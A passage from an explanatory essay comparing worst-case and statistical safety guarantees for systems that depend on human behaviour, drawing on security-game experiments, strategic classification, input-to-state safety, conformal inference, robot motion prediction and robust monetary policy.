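*Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) tested five kinds of schedule against 40 people, using seven sets of payoffs. New schedules based on psychological models beat the best earlier method, but the comparison didn't include maximin. The extended study, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013), added maximin and had at least 80 online workers play each game. Three schedules based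 on quantal response each gave the defender a better average result than maximin with all seven sets of payoffs. They also beat the schedule for a perfectly rational attacker by more than chance would explain in six of the seven. But maximin usually gave the defender the best result against the most damaging choice that any player made.

At one gate in that study, players gained one point if they succeeded and lost ten if they met a guard. Two of the methods treated this gate as one no sensible attacker would choose, and put a guard there at most 5% of the time. About 10% of players chose it anyway, and the defender lost six points for each successful attack. A guarantee that excluded this choice as unreasonable would have been wrong for those players.

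*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) tested MATCH against a quantal response schedule in 104 settings, with 363 people playing 8,823 games. MATCH won in two of the four settings taken from earlier work and drew in the other two. In the 100 new settings, it won in 42 and lost in six. The quantal response model predicted people's behavior badly. In 83 of the 100 new settings, a statistical test rejected its predictions of how often people would choose each gate.

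To check whether a wrong λ explained MATCH's wins, Pita and colleagues took 15 of the settings it had won, estimated a new λ for each from the players' choices, and ran the games again. The estimates ranged from 0.01, which is close to random choice, to 1.39. MATCH still won eight of the 15 and lost none, although choosing settings it had already won gave it an advantage.

A better model reversed the result. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the idea that people make mistakes but changed what they are trying to maximise. A correct expected gain requires players to multiply each payoff by its probability. The new model instead adds up three numbers:

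attractiveness of a gate = −9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty)

The penalty is a negative number, and the further below zero it is, the less attractive the gate becomes. The weights are estimates based on the choices of just 33 people. The new model's predictions passed the statistical test in 51 of 100 settings, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

They then compared schedules based on this model against MATCH in a study where 547 people played 11,102 games. In the table, a win means a difference in the defender's average result that is too large to attribute to chance.

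| Attackers | Gates | Model behind the fitted schedule | Fitted schedule won | No clear winner | MATCH won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers (Pita and colleagues) | 8 | Quantal response | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Online workers (Pita and colleagues) | 8 | Quantal response, λ estimated again | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Online workers (Nguyen and colleagues) | 8 | New model | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts (Nguyen and colleagues) | 8 | New model | 6 | 13 | 3 |
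| Online workers (Nguyen and colleagues) | 24 | New model | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers (Nguyen and colleagues) | 24 | New model, weights estimated again | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They played more rationally than the online workers but still made mistakes. In all 22 settings, the new model's schedule did better against them than the schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker. Its lead over MATCH was smaller with experts. That could mean skilled adversaries are harder to model, though a real difference is also harder to detect with only 27 players.

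Nguyen and colleagues also improved MATCH by giving it the new model of what attracts attackers and choosing β carefully. The fitted schedule then beat MATCH in only five settings and lost in three. So a good behavioural model helps even a method designed to withstand mistakes, but using a bad one can be worse than not modelling mistakes at all.

These results are good evidence that fitted models can improve a defender's average result, but much weaker evidence for a guarantee. The players chose from a fixed list of gates, for small sums, and had little reason to mislead the researchers about how they choose. A real attacker can invent a new target, or behave one way while the defender is collecting data and another way later. For example, a gang could commit only small tenant frauds for a year. A model that fitted that year's records very well could then lead the office to move its team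 away from landlords, after which the gang could invent 50 tenants.

### Rules that allow for gaming

Many people who game a rule want only to get a favourable decision and have no interest in harming the institution. Moritz Hardt and three colleagues studied this problem in 2016 under the name *strategic classification*. An institution publishes a rule for sorting applicants, and applicants can then change the features that the rule uses, at a cost. An applicant whose true features are x presents whichever features x′ give the largest value of

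(benefit of the decision at x′) − (cost of changing x to x′)

The institution chooses its rule with this response in mind.

Suppose the office pays landlords faster if their properties score at least 60 out of 100 in an inspection. Faster payment is worth £200 to a landlord, and hiding faults with fresh paint costs £20 for each extra point. Any landlord whose true score is at least 50 can reach 60 without spending more than the faster payment is worth. If the office raises the threshold to 70, only landlords with a true score of at least 60 can do this, so the rule again selects the landlords the office wanted. But a landlord with a true score of 65 has to spend £100 on paint to get the faster payment, which would have been free if the office could see true scores and had kept the threshold at 60.

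The new threshold also depends on the price of paint. If an extra point costs £10 instead of £20, landlords with a true score of 50 can reach 70. If the office inspects by photograph and an AI tool can fake an extra point for £1, every landlord can afford a perfect score, and no threshold will separate good properties from bad ones.

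## Whether worst-case or statistical guarantees fail more gradually

With the inspection threshold at 70 and paint at £20 a point, the office could promise that every landlord who gets faster payment has a true score of at least 60. The promise becomes false as soon as paint costs less than £20 a point, but the quality of the landlords who get through declines gradually as the price falls. At £18, the worst of them has a true score of about 59, which hardly matters. At £1, any landlord can get through.

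Graceful degradation depends on how much harm actually occurs, so a system can remain nearly safe even when its guarantee is false. A worst-case proof gives no information about what happens outside the set of conditions it covers, so something else has to limit harm there. The formal bound in a statistical guarantee weakens gradually, but it limits only the probability of failure and may hide how severe failures are and who they harm.

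### How far outside the limits

Control theorists have a precise way to express the idea that small disturbances should have small effects. Eduardo Sontag, in *Nonlinear systems, Lyapunov stability, and Input to State Stability*, describes a property called *input-to-state stability*, which he introduced in 1989. The formal definition is in Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*. Let x be the system's distance from where it should be, and u the disturbance. The system has the property if

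|x(t)| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(largest |u| so far)

The term β depends on the starting point x₀ and decays to zero over time. γ is zero without a disturbance and grows with it. So if the disturbance stays small, the system stays near its target however long it runs. The definition requires only that some such γ exists, so a system can satisfy it and still react to disturbances far too strongly to be safe.

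Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, adapted the idea to safe regions. Engineers usually leave a buffer inside a safety limit, but Kolathaya and Ames knew of no method for working out how large it should be. Their example is a system with a control u and a disturbance d:

dx/dt = −x + x²·(u + d)

The safe region is x ≤ 2. Without a disturbance, a controller that does nothing (u = 0) is provably safe. It also keeps x in the safe region under a constant disturbance d of up to 0.5. But if x starts at 2 and d is even slightly above 0.5, x grows without limit, and with d at 1 it becomes infinite after about 0.7 units of time. Kolathaya and Ames replace this controller with u = −x². If x starts in the safe region, it then can't exceed 2 + d²/4, where d is now the largest disturbance. With d at 1, that bound is 2.25.

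Both controllers are provably safe without disturbances, but only the new one has a bound on how far a disturbance can push the system. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) applies the method to cars, and *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies it to robots whose motors don't carry out commands exactly.

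The glucose equation gives a similar bound. In the earlier example, the largest permitted meal raised glucose by 3.6 mg/dL a minute, and an insulin action of 0.02 per minute could just cancel that rise at 180 mg/dL. If a larger meal raises glucose by 4 mg/dL a minute, the same insulin action keeps it from rising past 4/0.02, or 200 mg/dL. A meal that raises glucose 11% faster than the proof allows therefore takes it at most 11% over the limit. The bound holds because insulin removes glucose in proportion to how much there is, so the correction gets stronger as the error grows.

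At the low end, glucose falls gradually as leftover insulin action increases, but the fall can still end in a coma. In the earlier example, a leftover action of 0.004 per minute would hold the patient at 70. An action of 0.006 would bring glucose down to about 66, and one of 0.02 to about 47, well below the 54 that doctors treat as serious.

A queue doesn't correct itself this way. An office that can process 600 claims a day works no faster because 5,000 are waiting. If 610 arrive every working day, the backlog reaches 2,500 after a year and keeps growing. Sontag gives an equation of this type, in which the force that pulls the system back levels off as the error grows:

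dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u

The pull can never exceed about 1.57, so a constant disturbance of 1.6 drives x up forever. The equation has a weaker property, *integral* input-to-state stability, which limits the effect of a disturbance if its total over time is limited. An office that normally receives 550 claims a day can likewise clear a single rush of 500 extra claims in ten days.

The epidemic policy of Ames and colleagues fails gradually only up to a point. In the earlier example, 80% compliance raised infections from the cap of 200,000 to about 291,000. At 60% compliance, infections would level off at 1.2 million, and below about 56% they wouldn't level off at all. A government would need a good model of compliance to know how close it was to that threshold.

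People's reactions can also form a loop with the controller. Sontag describes a *small-gain theorem*, which gives conditions under which two systems with input-to-state stability keep it when each disturbs the other. In the simplest case, the product of their two amplification factors has to be below 1. If the office passes half of any disturbance on to claimants, and claimants pass 80% of that back, a disturbance of 10 grows to about 17 and levels off. It would keep growing if the product were 1 or more. The theorem's condition resembles the one for retraining to settle down, and the office has the same difficulty measuring it.

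### When the assumed probabilities are wrong

Let P be the distribution that a statistical guarantee assumes and Q the real one. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. If violations have a probability of at most δ under P, and the distance is at most η, then

Q(violation) ≤ P(violation) + η ≤ δ + η

If δ is 1% and η is 5%, the real probability of a violation is at most 6%. The bound rises gradually, because each extra percentage point of error in the distribution adds at most one point of risk. No smaller bound holds in general, since all five points of error may fall on cases that violate the specification, and an adversary would try to make that happen.

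However, the same five percentage points apply to every event. Suppose a device's maker has shown that, on a given day, glucose exceeds 180 with probability at most 1% and the patient falls into a coma with probability at most 0.01%. If η is 5%, the bounds rise to 6% and 5.01%, which are 6 and about 500 times the original bounds. A small error in the distribution therefore most weakens the guarantees against rare, severe events, which are the guarantees that matter most.

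The office would also have to know η. If a particular kind of bad day hasn't occurred in 59 independent days, the office can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 5%. But η has to cover every kind of day at once, including kinds nobody has thought to count.

Errors also accumulate over time, as in the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound of Dalrymple and colleagues. If people have a 1% chance of departing from the model at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one departure can reach about 63%. A guarantee that allowed a 1% chance of violation over the whole period would then allow up to 64%. The bound of Kolathaya and Ames doesn't grow with time, so if the disturbance never exceeds 1, x stays below 2.25 however long the system runs. This is a strong reason to prefer worst-case design for a system that has to run for years and whose disturbances have a known maximum.

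A statistical guarantee can also hold overall while failing a particular group. A 1% failure rate across two million households means 20,000 failures. If these all fall within a group that makes up 5% of households, perhaps those who can't read the office's letters, that group has a failure rate of 20% and everyone else has none. If the guarantee limits the overall failure rate to δ, a group that makes up a share w of the population can have a failure rate as high as δ/w. With a 1% limit, the system could fail every household in a group that makes up 1% of the population.

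One remedy is a separate guarantee for each group. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, do something similar for machines. They simulate a machine under many conditions, drawn from a distribution the user supplies, and score each run by how far it stays within its specification. For a glucose limit of 180, a peak of 165 would score 15 and a peak of 190 would score −10. For each region of conditions, they then calculate a range that contains the score with a chosen probability. If the whole range is above zero, they classify the region as safe, and if it is all below zero, as unsafe. If the range includes zero, they split the region and try again.

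This shows a designer where the guarantee holds, and the scores indicate how serious a violation would be. But the number of regions grows quickly with the number of conditions. Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the splits carefully. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each household would define over a million groups, with about two households in each. The office would have to decide in advance which groups to check, and it might not think of the group for which its letters don't work.

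### Allowing for wrong probabilities in advance

*Distributionally robust control* accounts for this kind of error in the design. The designer considers every distribution within a chosen distance of the estimated one and picks the action with the best worst-case result. If the benefits office tolerates a 6% chance of overcrowding and allows for a total variation error of 5%, it must limit its texts so that the estimated risk is at most 1%.

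If the office tolerates only a 4% chance of overcrowding, a number of texts passes only if it makes overcrowding impossible, because the worst distribution adds five percentage points to the probability of any overcrowding that could happen. The guarantee is then vacuous, much as it was when the model allowed all two million households to turn up.

The designer's choice of distance determines which surprises the guarantee covers. Total variation allows a small probability for an event whose estimated probability is zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, is infinite in that case, so a guarantee that uses it covers familiar events, such as bus strikes, becoming more frequent, but not events that the estimate rules out.

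The artificial pancreas of Paoletti and colleagues is closely related, since it prepares for the worst behaviour in a set learned from data. Its penalty for error also rises with the square of the distance from the glucose target, and doubles below the target because low glucose is more dangerous than a temporary high. Being 20 mg/dL too low therefore carries the same penalty as being about 28 too high. Because larger errors are penalised more, the controller keeps trying to limit the harm after glucose has left the safe band, whereas a controller that only counted violations would score a peak of 190 the same as one of 300.

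### Correcting the forecast as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to bound the error in advance. Their method adjusts a forecast after each outcome. Suppose the office publishes a range for the next day's visitors and wants the true number to fall outside it on 10% of days. The method keeps a setting αₜ, which is the error rate it currently aims for, and updates it every day:

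αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ·(0.1 − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005. Each miss then lowers the setting by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows it. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the error rate settles at one in ten.

The proof is short. If the setting falls below zero, the range includes every possible number, so the next forecast can't miss and the setting rises. If the setting goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next forecast must miss and the setting falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far hits and misses can get out of balance. Starting from a setting of 0.1, after T days

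|share of misses − 0.1| ≤ (0.9 + γ) / (γT)

This result is unusually general for one about human behaviour because it needs no assumption about where the data come from. It holds through a recession, and even if an adversary chooses the number of visitors each day.

But the guarantee takes effect slowly. With γ at 0.005, the bound takes 18,100 days, or about 50 years, to fall to one percentage point. Raising γ to 0.05 shortens this to about five years but makes the ranges fluctuate more.

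The method did much better than that in practice. Gibbs and Candès used it to forecast the volatility of 12 stocks, and its hit rate, averaged over two-year periods, stayed close to the 90% target for all of them. The hit rate swung widely when they stopped scaling the method's errors by the predicted volatility. A version that never adjusted its setting failed badly for Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method also stayed close to 90% in a reconstruction of the 2020 US election night that ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone.

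The method needs each outcome before it makes the next forecast. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes for later work, so an office that wants to forecast evictions over the coming year can't apply the method every day without modifying it.

As with retraining, a correct forecast doesn't make the outcome safe. A forecaster could meet the target by giving a range that includes every possible number nine days out of ten and an empty range on the tenth.

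Starting from a setting of 0.1, the method can also miss 23 times in a row before its range includes everything. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a guarantee that holds only on average over the whole stream of data as weaker than the usual kind. For visitor numbers, an average guarantee is often good enough. If each miss led to a coma or an eviction, many later successes would not undo the harm.

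Researchers have recently extended statistical methods to forecasts that change people's behaviour. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* proved a limit on such forecasts and cites conformal methods for interacting agents and for people who respond strategically. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, study how errors build up when an institution repeatedly updates its policy. An error in one estimate changes the policy, which changes the data behind the next estimate.

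Suppose each additional visitor in the office's weekly forecast attracts another half a visitor. Half of each week's random error then carries over to the next week, and the long-run standard deviation is about 15% larger than that of a single week's error. If each additional forecast visitor attracts 0.9 of a visitor, the long-run standard deviation is 2.3 times that of a single week's error. Gao and colleagues deliberately vary the policy to learn how the data respond, and give confidence regions for the policy at each round and for the stable point.

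*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), which has the same main title, gives a tax rate and a credit score cutoff as examples of such policies. It notes that many people don't answer surveys about a policy's effects, and it uses predictions to get more out of limited data. These methods could help an office that regularly changes its rules. But Gao and colleagues' confidence regions are exact only in the limit of infinite data, and they don't make an unsafe stable point safer.

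### Forecasts that widen when a person does something unexpected

Robots that move among people have to deal with wrong models of their behavior within seconds. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) predict a walker's steps with the quantal response formula from the security games. Steps that take the walker more directly to her presumed destination have a higher value and so a higher probability. They treat the parameter β, called λ in the security games, as a measure of how well the model currently fits her, and update it with every step by Bayes' rule.

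Suppose she can only go straight on or step aside, and stepping aside would add 0.3 metres to her route. If β is 10, the formula gives stepping aside a probability of about 5%. If β is 0.05, the probability is almost 50%. If the two values start out equally likely and she steps aside, the probability that β is 10 drops from 50% to 9%. The forecast then spreads out, and the robot gives her more room.

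Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter drone. When people walked around a coffee spill that the model didn't include, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed further away than versions with β fixed at 10 or 0.05, and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster. Reacting to surprises made the robot more cautious where needed and reduced unnecessary caution.

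The safety calculation combines a worst-case bound on how far the quadcopter can stray from its planned path with a probabilistic forecast of the walker, and it limits the risk of collision to 1%. But to save time, Fisac and colleagues use the highest risk at any single moment instead of the risk over the whole path, which they acknowledge is optimistic. They expect constant replanning to make up for this. They also assume that the walker doesn't react to the robot, which is necessarily true of people in recordings.

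*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that relies less on exact probabilities. It discards a person's unlikely actions and treats all the others as equally possible. In one example, the model contained two destinations, but the person walked straight towards a third, midway between them. An ordinary Bayesian forecast gave that path too little probability, and the robot and the person collided. The new method included the path in its forecast, and the robot kept clear. The method still needs a model good enough to separate likely actions from unlikely ones, and a threshold for discarding actions that isn't too high.

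Bansal and colleagues also calculate how long a robot may need to recognise what a person is doing. In their example, the robot's model starts with a 90% probability that a person is moving at random, when she is walking roughly straight. Raising the probability of straight walking to 90% takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds, depending on her exact path. Until then, the robot can plan for both possibilities.

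Even if both kinds of forecast fail completely, physics still limits where the person can be. If she moves at no more than one metre a second, she is within two metres of her last position after two seconds. The quadcopter's room was 3.66 metres wide, so someone in the middle could reach any corner in about 2.6 seconds. The limit is useful only because the robot gets new measurements and replans in much less time than that.

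Beliefs have no known limit on how fast they can change. One message can persuade someone that their bank is about to fail, and a million people can read it in the same minute. A share price can also fall sharply between one trade and the next. The limits that do exist mostly come from rules, such as notice periods, daily caps on withdrawals and trading halts. For example, American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, unless it is late in the day.

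A designer can put such a rule into a model much as a roboticist uses walking speed, provided the institution will enforce it in a crisis. But the rule limits only what people do. Investors can still become more frightened during a trading halt, and some may sell earlier because they expect one. A daily cap on withdrawals gives a bank time to find more cash, but customers may withdraw the maximum every day.

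### Interest-rate rules in rival models of the economy

Some economists have looked for policies that work acceptably even if their preferred model is wrong. In *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (2003), Andrew Levin and John Williams tested interest-rate rules in several rival models of the economy. Earlier research had mostly allowed for small errors around a single model, which is little help if the economy behaves like a different model altogether.

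Suppose a central bank raises its interest rate by k points for every point by which inflation exceeds its target. In model A, each point on the interest rate lowers next year's inflation by 0.5 points. In model B, it lowers it by 1.5 points. If inflation is one point too high this year, next year's excess is:

| Response, k | In model A | In model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
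| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 |

A response of 2 is perfect if model A is right. If model B is right, the error doubles and changes sign every year, from 1 to −2, then 4, then −8. A response of 1 halves the error every year in both models, though it isn't the best response in either.

Levin and Williams found rules that did well in all their models only when the central bank gave substantial weight to stabilising both output and inflation. They found no such rule when the bank's only goal was to stabilise inflation. They explain the difference by measuring each model's *fault tolerance*, or how quickly results get worse as policy moves away from the best policy for that model. This is close to graceful degradation, and it depends on the specified objective as well as on the economy. Similarly, a benefits office told only to minimise fraud might find no policy that works acceptably under every plausible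 account of how claimants behave.

These tests were run in models, so they don't show how the rules would work in a real economy that none of the models resembles. Still, testing a policy in rival models is much easier than listing everything people might do, and it can reveal rules that would be disastrous if their designers' theory were wrong.

### Which guarantee suits which system

The choice between worst-case and statistical guarantees depends mainly on whether the harm is reversible, how quickly the controller learns of a failure, whether anyone wants it to fail, and whether known limits apply.

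| Decision | Can someone undo the harm? | When does failure show? | Adversary? | Known limits | Most suitable guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose | Usually, but not always | Within the hour | Rarely | Rates of eating, absorption and pumping | Worst-case, with a margin |
| Robot's path near a walker | Not after a serious collision | Within seconds | Rarely | Walking speed | Worst-case limits on movement, with a statistical forecast inside them |
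| Appointments on an ordinary Tuesday | Mostly | The same day | Rarely | Size of the building, but not of the crowd | Statistical, with regular correction |
| Refusal of a claim that may lead to eviction | Often not | After weeks or months | Sometimes | Few, apart from legal deadlines | A rule about notice and appeals |
| Vote that can empty a treasury | Often not | After the money has gone | Yes | Only those in the voting rules | A worst-case rule about what a vote can do |

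A worst-case guarantee is most useful when one failure would be disastrous and engineers can justify a bound on the disturbance. It also protects against an adversary who always chooses the worst case, as the maximin schedule does in the security games. If the system has a margin and its correction grows with the error, it can tolerate disturbances slightly outside the bound.

A statistical guarantee works best for frequent decisions with small, reversible errors. Planning appointments around the worst imaginable crowd would keep the office from inviting a useful number of people, while a forecast that is right nine times in ten lets it plan its staffing. The office sees its mistakes by the end of the day and can correct the next forecast. It should still check the error rate for different groups, since even a small error can be serious for someone who has to travel a long way.

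Neither a worst-case nor a statistical guarantee on outcomes suits a decision that is irreversible, has slow feedback, and depends on behaviour with no known limit. Sometimes the office can change the decision instead, as the rule against stopping payments during an appeal does. A family then no longer loses its home to a wrong decision before a tribunal can correct it. The office will make some payments it can't recover, but it can count them and budget for them.
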